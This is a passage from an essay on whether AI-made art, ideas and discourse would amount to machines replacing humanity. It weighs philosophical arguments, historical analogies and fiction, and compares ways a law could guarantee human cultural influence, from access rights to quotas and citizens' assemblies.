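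"Nearly the same" is vague, which leads to an old puzzle. If people make their culture this year, a tiny fall in their influence surely can't mean that they no longer make it next year. But repeating this reasoning often enough leads to the conclusion that people still make their culture when they have no influence over it. The philosopher Kit Fine developed one solution, in which a vague claim is definitely true if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line, and definitely false if it is false wherever one could reasonably draw it.

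Suppose the share of influence people need in order to count as making their culture could reasonably be set anywhere between 10% and 50%. Suppose also that their share starts at 100% and falls by a twentieth of its current value each year. It drops below 50% in year 14 and below 10% in year 45. For the 31 years in between, there is no definite answer to whether people make their culture. By year 90, their share is below 1% and they definitely no longer make their culture.

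In *Imaginary Magnitude* (1973), a collection of introductions to books that don't exist, Stanisław Lem takes a similar view of machines that learn to think. His invented scholars report that nobody can identify when machines crossed from mechanical chatter to thought, because the change was gradual. The scholars still use both categories.

Vagueness therefore doesn't defeat the second premise, though it means nobody could name the day people stopped making their culture. We already describe other gradual changes this way, as when we say that tractors had partly replaced horses by one date and largely replaced them by another. But a theory of vagueness can't repair the first premise, because a defender still has to explain why humanity would end at whichever level she picks.

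### Machines as heirs

Some people would reject the third premise because machines learned to write and compose from human work. In their view, the culture machines produce is still human culture. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future intelligent machines our "mind children" in *Mind Children* (1988), and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth but would be our children.

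An heir is still somebody else, though. When a daughter takes over her father's shop, it stays in the family, but he no longer runs it. Moravec himself described the human race as usurped by its artificial offspring. The heir view therefore offers a reason not to mind the conclusion more than it denies the third premise.

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) concludes that the "good and decent thing" is for our species to let artificial creatures replace it. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with everything that matters morally in ours, including consciousness and creativity, and leave out vices such as cruelty. He also holds that if we can greatly improve the lives of future generations with fairly little sacrifice, we should do so, even if this changes who those generations are. In his view, human lives fall far short of the best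 possible, and they use land and energy that could support artificial creatures with much better lives. He would not force anyone, and suggests that each human generation could be much smaller than the last.

He considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than people, and that their makers could keep a token number of humans in small communities. He grants that some readers will find his conclusion so unacceptable that they reject one of his assumptions instead.

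Shiller's argument depends on artificial creatures having better lives than people, so it gives little support to machine culture in itself. The machines in the reference case may have no experiences. If so, they gain nothing when they take over songwriting, and only people benefit.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want artificial successors only as insurance against extinction. If a slow disaster such as climate change were going to kill everyone, people could build humanoid robots that reproduced particular individuals' memories, manners and tastes. Lavazza and Vilaça think even robots without consciousness would preserve part of humanity's value, and that "human culture would continue to produce its effects" on the robots' society. They compare having such a successor to having a child and passing on one's culture.

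Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that achievements are worth much if nobody is conscious of them. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, even if we spent them finishing an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also imagines a world in which systems like AlphaZero keep advancing science and culture with no conscious observer. His objection is strong against a world without people, but it is weaker in the reference case because people are there to enjoy the songs. But if machine culture has value mainly because people enjoy it, that culture is a poor substitute for people.

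Farrell and colleagues give a different reason to reject the third premise. They think large models mainly give people access to what others have accumulated. If so, the culture still comes from humans. They add that tens of thousands of workers rate the models' answers and that users have to steer the models with prompts. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) likewise rejects the idea that such models are becoming agents with their own motives. If this view is right, large models have not replaced human authors any more than libraries have.

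But the third premise doesn't need an agent. Cranes and shipping containers replaced most dock workers, and they have no desires or beliefs. The comparison with a library is also weaker when a model produces something new. *Mathematics and AI* (2026), an essay on the University of Oxford's website, discusses the Jacobian conjecture, which stood from 1884 until July 2026, when a counterexample of a few lines, found by AI and not contained in any library, disproved it.

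Farrell and colleagues also warn that a few owners control the large models, which is a more serious problem for the third premise. If a company's staff decide what its system writes about and which views it favours, humans still make the culture, but only a few thousand of them do. Most people would have lost their influence to other people, as has often happened before.

### A deposed king and a lost language

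William and Mary replaced James II on the English throne in 1689. James had fled to France, where he lived until 1701, so a person can be replaced while still alive. But "they replaced James" is short for "they replaced him as king", since nobody replaced him as his children's father. Being king wasn't part of what made him James, so his case doesn't meet the condition in the fourth premise.

The premise is more plausible for things that exist to perform a role. If a city dissolves its orchestra and hires another, the new orchestra has replaced the old one, even though all the old players are alive. But if the old players keep rehearsing together, their orchestra still exists, though it has lost its post. People in the reference case are more like the orchestra that keeps rehearsing, since they still make works together for anyone who wants them.

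The history of languages gives some support to each side. In the centuries after the Arab conquest of Egypt, Arabic gradually replaced Coptic, the last form of the ancient Egyptian language. Coptic now survives mainly in church services, but few people would say that Arabs replaced the Egyptians. Egyptians became authors in Arabic, and one of them, Naguib Mahfouz, won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1988.

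The Old Prussians, a Baltic people, fared worse. The Teutonic Knights, a German military order, conquered them in the thirteenth century. Many died or fled, and the rest gradually became German speakers. The Old Prussian language died out in the early eighteenth century, and by then "Prussian" had come to mean a kind of German. We say that the Old Prussians disappeared, even though some of their descendants survived. So the fourth premise can be true of a people, because a shared culture is part of what makes it a people.

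Humanity differs from a people such as the Old Prussians in two ways that weaken the comparison. The Old Prussians' descendants became Germans, but people who listen to machine-made songs don't become machines. Customs also distinguish a people from its neighbours, whereas humanity has so far included everyone who had customs. If machines developed a separate culture and dealt with humans as a foreign nation would, humanity might come to seem like one people among others, and the comparison would be closer.

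### Every generation gives way to the next

The argument may apply too broadly. Everyone who made the culture of 1900 is dead and other people make today's, so by similar reasoning each generation replaces the one before. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that much of what people fear from AI they would also fear from their distant descendants, who will have strange values and more power than we do. If we accept that our descendants will take over from us, perhaps we should accept machines doing so too.

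Humanity survives the passing of generations as a club survives when old members die and new ones join. But this answer is incomplete, because someone who shares Moravec's view can regard machines as new members. We still need to know what would make machines different from our grandchildren.

Upbringing explains more than kinship does, since adopted children inherit a family's culture as fully as its other children do. Hundreds of millions of parents and teachers spend about twenty years on each new generation, so a great many people help decide what it will be like. Machines also learn from what people have written, but a few companies decide how they behave. This difference need not be permanent, because the public could in principle have more say in how companies train the machines.

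A more important difference is that people normally get a turn at shaping their culture. Aristotle described free citizens as ruling and being ruled in turn, and culture has worked somewhat like that. A woman born in 1950 grew up with her elders' songs and standards, could help change them as an adult, and may dislike what her grandchildren have done with them since. Her grandchildren will have to give way to later generations too. In the reference case, each new generation grows up with a culture that machines made, and has hardly any chance to change it before the next generation is born. Most people in the past were largely audiences and had only a little influence on their culture, but in the reference case nearly all later generations have even less.

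AI also differs from generational change in speed. Older people usually have decades to get used to what the young are doing. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, recalls planning to write about AI's effect on his field when he heard that Fermat's Last Theorem had a computer-checkable proof. A week later he was about to try again when news broke of an AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Speed affects how hard the change is and whether people can respond in time, but it doesn't determine whether the change is replacement, because people would end up with just as little influence if machines took 300 years to take over the culture.

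These differences show that one can't defend the reference case simply by saying that every generation gives way to the next. But they don't show that humanity has ended, because later generations who never get their turn must exist in order to lose the share of power that earlier ones had.

### Consent and reversibility

Consent affects whether a change wrongs anyone, but not whether it is a replacement. Edward VIII gave up the British throne voluntarily in 1936, and his brother still replaced him, just as William and Mary had replaced James II. Shiller would let humanity die out only in line with people's wishes, and he still calls the result replacement.

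It is also hard to tell whether people in the reference case consented, since they chose only one song or film at a time. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people who avoid AI will increasingly lose touch with the culture and with one another. People might need AI to access some parts of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Lavazza and Vilaça point out that nobody chooses the world they are born into. Even so, later generations can object to what their ancestors gave away.

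Whether losing cultural authorship counts as replacement depends partly on whether people could take it back. In 1811 George III was too ill to rule Britain, so his son became regent and carried out the king's duties for nine years. George remained king, and the law allowed him to resume his powers if he recovered. If people could likewise go back to making culture whenever they wanted, AI would be closer to standing in for them, as the regent did for the king, than to replacing them.

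People in the reference case could switch entirely to human works tomorrow and never run short. If each of the 2 million human works produced in a year took an hour to read, watch or hear, one person would need 228 years without sleep to get through them. But to take back cultural authorship, people would have to switch together. Someone who switches alone can no longer talk to her friends about what they have been watching, and her choice has almost no effect on the culture.

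*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, describes them as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions stop serving people. It notes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people would have more time to understand what machines had made and build on it themselves.

Mathematicians are already trying to keep control of their field. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that Tao urged his colleagues to decide for themselves where to use AI rather than let outsiders set the rules. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which calls for action on the problems AI raises for mathematical research. If mathematicians can make rules for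 using AI and get people to follow them, they will keep a good deal of power over mathematics even if machines prove most theorems.

A permanent loss of authorship is therefore closer to replacement than one that people could reverse. The reference case could be either.

### Ted Chiang's interpreters

Ted Chiang's story *Catching crumbs from the table* (2000) takes the form of an editorial in a science journal that has received no original research for 25 years. All discoveries now come from metahumans, whose brains were altered by gene therapy before they developed. They share their findings through a neural link that ordinary humans can't use. Human scientists now interpret metahuman work, some by deciphering poor translations of papers and others by taking devices apart to find out how they work. The editorial argues that this is real science and that humans are in no danger of "assimilation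 or extinction".

The argument works fairly well if we apply it to human science instead of humanity. A research tradition plausibly has to make discoveries to continue, and in the story only metahumans make them. So metahumans have replaced humans as discoverers, but they haven't replaced humanity, which still has its own culture, journals and an economy of abundance.

Some mathematicians might dispute even the narrower conclusion. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems and proofs were always a residue of mathematical work, and that its real product is human understanding. *Mathematics and AI* similarly complains that AI solves major problems without adding any understanding. On this view, Chiang's interpreters still do the most important part of science. *Math after AI* (2026) also expects that human mathematicians will still be needed, especially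 in education, though it doubts that an academic field could survive by refusing to use AI. But this view can reassure the interpreters only while they succeed in understanding the science, and in the story even the most brilliant humans find the translations puzzling.

The story also raises a problem for the view that a takeover by our own children can't be replacement. Metahumans are the children of human parents, and the editorial seems to include them in "our species". Yet the scientists have lost their role as completely as they would have to machines. Parents who let their metahuman child join metahuman culture watch the child become incomprehensible to them, and almost nobody chooses the gene therapy any more. Kinship is little help to the scientists because they can't follow their successors' work or join in it.

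The editorial ends with a reminder that the people who invented the technology behind metahumans were no smarter than its readers. The readers can be proud of that, but they have still lost their work.

### Lem's literature by machines

Lem's invented scholars study "bitic" literature, which they define as any work whose real author is not human. In its early phase, machines write about human concerns. Machines assigned to translate Dostoevsky into English write a new Russian novel during a rest period. The novel fits a gap in Dostoevsky's work so well that an expert is sure it is authentic, although he knows Dostoevsky never wrote it. In a later phase, machines take only language from people and write as if humanity didn't exist. People can't understand the hardest of these texts, even with other machines to interpret them.

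In Lem's account, the imitations, rather than the later, more alien works, put writers of thrillers, pornography and science fiction out of work. A novelist is unlikely to lose readers to a book that nobody can understand. Machines can take over a role only if they make the kind of thing that people used to make. So the more machine culture resembles human culture, the better it fits the description of an heir, and the more easily it can displace human authors. Showing that machine-made works continue the human tradition therefore doesn't show that people kept their part in it.

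One of Lem's scholars sees no more reason to despair over bitic literature than over cosmology, since everyone accepts that people will never understand the whole universe. This is some comfort about the texts that nobody can read, but less about the imitations, because they can take people's jobs.

### The case for calling it disempowerment

The rival conclusion is that people in the reference case have lost power, but nobody has replaced humanity. Kulveit and colleagues' wording roughly fits this view. They write of AI replacing human thought in its cultural roles, but they describe human culture as marginalized in the relative case and as replaced only in the most extreme form of the absolute case.

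One reason to follow them is that we need a separate word for what Shiller proposes. Someone who opposes human extinction should be able to say so without also condemning a world in which everyone is alive and writing songs.

Another objection is that calling living people replaced can harm them. The Ojibwe historian Jean O'Brien showed in *Firsting and Lasting* (2010) that local histories in nineteenth-century New England repeatedly announced the death of a town's last Indian while Native people were still living there. Such stories made it easier to ignore Native people's claims. If people came to believe machines had already replaced humanity, they might see no point in trying to regain their influence.

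Someone who prefers "replacement" could answer that "disempowerment" can fail to describe the change at all. Suppose people in the reference case could stop the machines tomorrow but don't want to. They have kept their power, yet they live mostly by stories that no human wrote. "Replacement" describes that change better, as long as one specifies the role in which machines have replaced people.

If AI produces most art, ideas and discourse, then machines have replaced people as the main makers of culture, and people have lost power if they can't take that role back. The claim that machines have replaced humanity also requires a reason to think that humanity exists only while it is the main author of its culture. The analogies with kings, orchestras and peoples don't provide one, and neither do the stories by Chiang and Lem.

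## What a guarantee against replacement could say about culture

Lawmakers who want to promise that AI will never replace humanity can state which losses they mean to prevent without agreeing on what humanity is. A guarantee could treat culture in at least five ways, and the reference case complies with some versions but not others. The clauses in the table are invented examples.

| What the guarantee covers | Example of a clause | Does the reference case breach it? |
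| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about culture | AI shall not cause human extinction | No |
| Access | Everyone shall be able to understand and enjoy the culture around them | No |
| Opportunity | Everyone shall have a fair chance to create and to reach others | Only if services rank human works unfairly |
| A minimum share | Human works shall receive at least 40% of attention | Yes, they receive 5% |
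| Direction | People shall remain able to change the course of the common culture | Unclear, since nobody there has tried |

### Leaving culture out

A guarantee could promise only that people will survive and keep their legal rights. The reference case fully complies with that promise, and a census and the courts could detect most breaches. Governments have often used power over art to silence critics, so some drafters will want a guarantee to include as little about culture as possible.

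A promise that only bans extinction would permit strange outcomes, such as Shiller's token number of humans in small communities. Drafters who want to leave culture out also need to say so. If they don't define "replace", judges may have to decide decades later whether it covers culture, and by then machines may have written most of what those judges have read on the subject.

### Access to culture

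Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, recognizes everyone's right to take part in cultural life. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States, home to several of the largest AI companies, signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it. *General comment No. 21* (2009), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, explains what the right includes. Such comments carry weight with courts and governments but aren't legally binding.

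The committee divides the right into participation, access and contribution. Access covers understanding one's own culture and other people's, getting an education, and benefiting from what others have created. People in the reference case have all of this. A guarantee of access would protect them only from absolute disempowerment.

To detect a breach, inspectors could ask a sample of adults each year to explain the most popular news reports, songs and films. A company could evade the test by giving everyone an assistant that explains these works in simple words. People would then pass, though they couldn't tell whether the explanations were right. Inspectors would have to test people without the assistant.

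Access also depends on what people can find. Alexandra Xanthaki, the UN's special rapporteur in the field of cultural rights, points out in *Artificial intelligence and creativity* (2025), a report to the General Assembly, that works become less accessible when algorithms don't highlight them, and that a streaming service which also produces films tends to promote its own. A music service has a similar incentive if it can generate songs for almost nothing but has to pay royalties on human ones. It could keep every human song in its catalogue, and so comply with a promise of access, while rarely playing one to anyone who hadn't searched for it.

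### A fair chance to create and be heard

Human rights law already protects more than access to culture. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights defines contribution to culture as everyone's right to be "involved in creating the spiritual, material, intellectual and emotional expressions of the community". People also have a right to help make the policies that affect their cultural rights. Xanthaki stresses that these rights belong to everyone, not just recognized artists, and contrasts democratic societies with those that divide people into creators and "mere executors or consumers".

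The reference case probably doesn't breach this right as it stands, since anyone there may create. The right doesn't include an audience, and it hardly could, because a right to be heard by strangers would oblige them to listen. A guarantee could promise a fair process, in which no service ranks a work lower because a human made it or because human work costs more to supply.

Investigators could test for breaches the way they test for discrimination by employers, by sending out pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They might upload 1,000 pairs of similar songs and toss a coin to decide which song in each pair to credit to a human. If the service ignored the credit, the human-credited song would rank higher in about 500 pairs. A count below 469 or above 531 would occur by chance only about one time in twenty.

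A company could evade the promise by putting a human name on machine work. According to Xanthaki, Amazon and other major platforms already present AI-generated books as works by authors, and some of these books use the identities of real writers. A publisher that paid a thousand people to sign machine-written novels would appear to give a thousand novelists a chance.

People also need time and money to use an opportunity. Xanthaki cites a 2024 study, done for an international body of authors' societies, that estimated generative AI could put 24% of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026) describes a report on more than 120 countries by UNESCO, the UN's culture agency, which warns of mounting financial pressure on creators. These warnings matter less in the reference case, where everyone is prosperous. In a poorer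 world, a fair chance would require public money. Xanthaki recommends that cultural funding support work that doesn't rely on AI as well as work that does.

The other main treaty is UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005). Its members promise to "endeavour" to create an environment that encourages people to make and distribute their own cultural expressions. When these expressions are at risk of extinction or under serious threat, a state may take "all appropriate measures" to protect them. But a state that thinks another has broken the convention can only negotiate, seek mediation or ask for conciliation, and any state may opt out of conciliation when it joins.

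Diplomats wrote the convention to protect human cultures from one another, and its wording is hard to apply to AI. It defines cultural expressions as resulting from "the creativity of individuals, groups and societies", which seems to exclude a song that no person shaped, but it covers artistic creation by any means or technology. It also lets states reserve opportunities for domestic cultural goods, and a government with a successful AI company might try to count that company's songs as domestic.

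The convention's members have begun to revise how it applies. In June 2025, according to the Canadian coalition CDCE (2025), they agreed to study a binding protocol on the digital environment and to update their guidelines for generative AI. That September, a UNESCO expert group published recommendations on AI and culture (introduced in NEMO's *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture*). According to IFCCD (2026), an international federation of cultural coalitions, the convention's governing committee recommended a protocol in February 2026 but postponed the new guidelines. The members' full conference, which would have to adopt the protocol, next meets in 2027.

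The federation had strong reservations about recognizing a "right to use AI" as part of artistic freedom. It wants to protect human creators from a flood of AI content. But for some people, such as an illustrator who has lost the use of her hands, AI may be the only way to keep making pictures. A guarantee of opportunity that excluded people who work with AI would remove some of the opportunities it was meant to protect.

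### Reserving a share for human work

A minimum share is the first of the five possible guarantees that the reference case clearly breaches. It also has the longest track record, because several countries have reserved airtime for their own music.

A 1994 French law required 40% of the songs radio stations played between 6.30 am and 10.30 pm to be in French, and at least half of those to be new. *The CSA Sanctions Eight Radio Stations for Failure to Comply* (Blocman, 1999) reports that eight stations with national audiences had missed the target for months before the regulator put them on notice. French-language music gained airtime between 1997 and 2005, although figures for the later years show that the number of different French titles fell.

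Critics later complained that some stations met the quota by playing the same ten French songs over and over, according to The Local's *French music quotas a necessary evil that must stay* (2015). The Connexion's *Radio stations fight tough quotas* describes a proposed remedy, under which a station's ten most played French songs would stop counting if they made up more than half of its French music. Osborne's *France reduces legal quota on number of French songs* (2016) reports that in March 2016 members of parliament voted to lower the quota to 35% but require more recent songs. Osborne adds that the rule had been an obstacle for French artists such as Daft Punk, who sang in English to reach listeners abroad. The quota therefore did not help some of the most influential French musicians.

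Kyle and Niu (2017), in *Strategic responses to cultural quotas*, studied the playlists of major French stations from 2013 to 2016. They found that stations adjusted what they played within the limits of the quota, which reduced the audience for French-language music at many of them. A station can do this by saving French songs for hours when few people are listening.

Canadian stations used the same trick earlier. From 1971 the broadcasting regulator required 30% of the music on AM radio to be Canadian, a figure it later raised to 35% for popular music. Some stations played their Canadian songs late at night or early in the morning, which people in the business called "beaver hours". The regulator responded by also requiring 35% between 6 am and 6 pm on weekdays. Many Canadians credit the rule with creating a national music industry, but it is hard to separate its effect from those of public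 grants and a growing population.

Drafters of a quota for human work would have to base it on either attention or distribution, because nobody knows how to measure influence share. Suppose a distribution quota required a service to fill 40% of its recommendations with human songs, and listeners played machine-made songs to the end but skipped human ones a quarter of the way through. Human songs would then get 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 units of listening for every 0.6 units that machine-made songs got, or about 14% of the total. A service that wanted to keep that share low could recommend human songs that its users were likely to skip.

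A floor on attention would prevent this, but only by interfering with what people do in their free time. In the reference case, someone who spends five hours a day on culture would have to spend two of them on human works to reach 40%, instead of the fifteen minutes she chooses now. Even people who wish human art had a larger audience might resent being told to spend more time on it.

Rules on distribution are easier to defend against this objection. The French quota applied to radio stations, and listeners could still buy any record they liked. France's highest administrative court considered the quota in a 1998 case involving the station Fun Radio. It held that 40% was not disproportionate, because the aim was to defend the French language and renew its songs, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law. The UN committee similarly requires limits on cultural rights to have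 a legitimate aim and restrict people as little as possible.

Somebody also has to decide what people see first, with or without a quota. In the reference case, a person who spent one second on each of a year's billion new works would need almost 32 years to get through them. She relies on a ranking, and the company that designs it already limits her choices in practice. A quota on recommendations changes the ranking but leaves her free to search for anything else. If she has told the service that she prefers machine-made songs, however, even this quota gives her something she didn't ask for, so it is easier to justify as a default she can turn off.

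### Who decides what is human-made

Deezer already has a stricter version of such a default. It doesn't recommend the AI tracks it detects, so it in effect aims at a 100% human quota in its recommendations, though users can still find and play those tracks through search. It also plans a search filter that users can switch on and off. According to Wendel, Deezer has labelled more than 14 million albums as AI-generated. It withholds royalties for streams it finds to be fraudulent, but it has not banned AI music and says that removing it or refusing to pay for it would need careful thought.

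Other music companies have different rules for AI music. In January 2026 the online store Bandcamp banned music that AI had generated wholly or in substantial part. The same month, Sweden's official chart excluded a popular song credited to a singer called Jacub because it was mainly AI-generated, although its makers insisted that people had written it and used AI as a tool. In November 2025 a song by an AI act called Breaking Rust topped one of Billboard's country sales charts in the United States. Spotify accepts AI music, but in September 2025 it announced rules against unauthorized voice clones and spam, and a way for artists to state how they used AI.

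Suppose the woman with the song about her grandmother's boat writes the words herself, and a machine composes the tune and sings it. Deezer's policy covers only "fully" AI-generated tracks, so it might not apply to her song. The song would break a ban on music that AI made in substantial part, and it might also be ineligible for a chart that excluded songs generated mainly by AI.

A test for human work could follow the one Canada uses for its quota. A song normally qualifies as Canadian if it meets two of four conditions on who composed the music, who performed it, where it was performed and who wrote the lyrics. A similar test would reject the boat song if the woman only wrote the words, but accept it if she also sang it. This method can give silly results, though. In the early 1990s, songs by the Canadian singer Bryan Adams did not count as Canadian because he had written them with a foreign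 producer and recorded them abroad. The regulator later changed the rule on shared credits.

Detectors of machine-made work would have trouble when so many works are machine-made. If a detector with the error rates Deezer reports for its own checked every work in the reference case, it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 2 million human works. But it would miss about 2 million of the 998 million machine-made ones, so roughly half of the works that passed as human would be machine-made, even if nobody tried to fool it.

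Regulators would therefore need evidence of how people made their works. Xanthaki recommends common standards for tracing AI-generated content, and artists could also keep drafts or recordings of their sessions. These demands would be a nuisance for amateurs, and a publisher that paid people to sign machine-written novels could also pay them to fake drafts. Random inspections and heavy fines might deter large companies. They would do little about a novelist who gets her plots from a chatbot but writes every sentence herself, because any workable quota would count her novels as human-made.

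### Keeping the ability to change direction

A guarantee could instead promise that people will always be able to change the direction of their culture. They have this ability if they could agree on a different direction and move their culture that way within a generation, without unbearable sacrifice. They would need to know which works machines had made, be able to alter recommendation systems, and have some way of reaching a decision together. Enough people would also have to know how to write, compose and teach without machines.

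The table in the reference case doesn't show whether people there meet these conditions. Their small share of influence doesn't in itself breach the guarantee, since they may be content with the culture. The guarantee would be breached if they wanted to change the culture and failed, or if they would have failed had they tried.

The second kind of breach is hard to detect without a trial. A country could run one before any breach is suspected, as hospitals test backup generators before the power fails. Several regions might each vote for a specific change, such as more children's stories set in the region, and a lottery would decide whose requests were met first. If children in the regions chosen first were hearing more such stories five years later than children elsewhere, people could still steer at least that part of their culture.

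Companies could evade such a test by granting small requests and obstructing large ones. They could also influence what people ask for, especially if voters prepared with the help of AI advisers. A company might give human editors the power to overrule its algorithms, knowing they would never use it. Sahoo anticipates this and counts human oversight as meaningful only if people overrule the system more often than a set minimum. But editors can meet that minimum by overruling the system on trivial matters.

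Sahoo's plan for governing AI's effects on culture comes close to a guarantee of direction. It has four tiers:

- Measurement: companies whose AI systems have a large cultural reach report every quarter on how those systems affect the Cultural Human Influence Index. If any of the index's four scores falls sharply within a year, companies have to justify their products to a regulator.
- Citizens' assemblies: members selected by lot decide what their communities want from each kind of cultural AI. Indigenous peoples, linguistic minorities and other marginalized groups have guaranteed seats, and the decisions bind regulators.
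- Standards: regulators turn the decisions into rules. AI companions might have to disclose that they are machines, for example, and companies might have to share licensing revenue so that human creators can make a living.
- International coordination: a body that gives more weight to cultural diversity than to wealth helps countries recognize one another's standards. It can recommend a pause in deployment if human influence falls sharply around the world.

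Each assembly would work in 18-month cycles, which is slow compared with AI development, so Sahoo would require companies to get permission before releasing a new class of cultural product. The paper includes a proof that a new class causes no cultural disempowerment during its review. The proof holds only because nobody can use the product yet, and the same reasoning would apply to a ban on anything.

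Requiring permission restricts expression more than a quota does. An assembly that can block a new kind of storytelling program might block one because it makes fun of the assembly. Sahoo would let judges overturn decisions that violate fundamental rights, but concedes that organized interests could still capture the assemblies. The plan would be easier to accept if the assemblies could control labels and default rankings but not stop anyone from publishing.

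Sahoo also admits that a community might freely choose more AI culture, even though this would lower its score on the index. Sahoo thinks the plan must respect that choice while keeping the means to reverse it. A guarantee of direction can allow this, but under a guarantee of a minimum share, the community's own decision would be a breach.

### Promises that outlast their reasons

A guarantee that AI will never replace humanity is meant to last, but ideas about art change. In 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography the mortal enemy of art. If France had then promised to reserve most of its exhibition space for handmade pictures forever, later photographers would have had to fight a rule made by people who couldn't imagine their work. People in 2100 may think of composing with machines the way we think of taking photographs.

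Human rights law offers some protection against this. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights describes culture as "a living process" with a past, a present and a future. It permits special measures to make groups equal in practice, but says governments must end them once they have achieved their aims. A quota for human work fits this requirement badly, because as long as machines kept getting better and cheaper, the quota might never achieve its aim and could become permanent.

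Drafters could answer the objection by protecting people's ability to choose later and leaving the content of culture alone. They could require companies to keep records of which works machines made, and schools to teach children to write and make music without machine help. They could also require every quota or default ranking to expire unless voters renewed it. Thomas Jefferson similarly proposed in 1789 that all laws lapse after 19 years so that no generation could bind the next. Each generation could then decide how much of its culture should come from people, even if it wanted almost none.

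Even this rule makes one thing permanent, because it doesn't let a generation give up the choice for later ones. John Stuart Mill defended a similar limit in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be free to sell himself into slavery. The case is stronger here because a generation that gave up the choice would give up its grandchildren's freedom as well as its own. One drawback of the rule is that children would spend years learning to write and play music when machines could do both better, and some of them would hate it.
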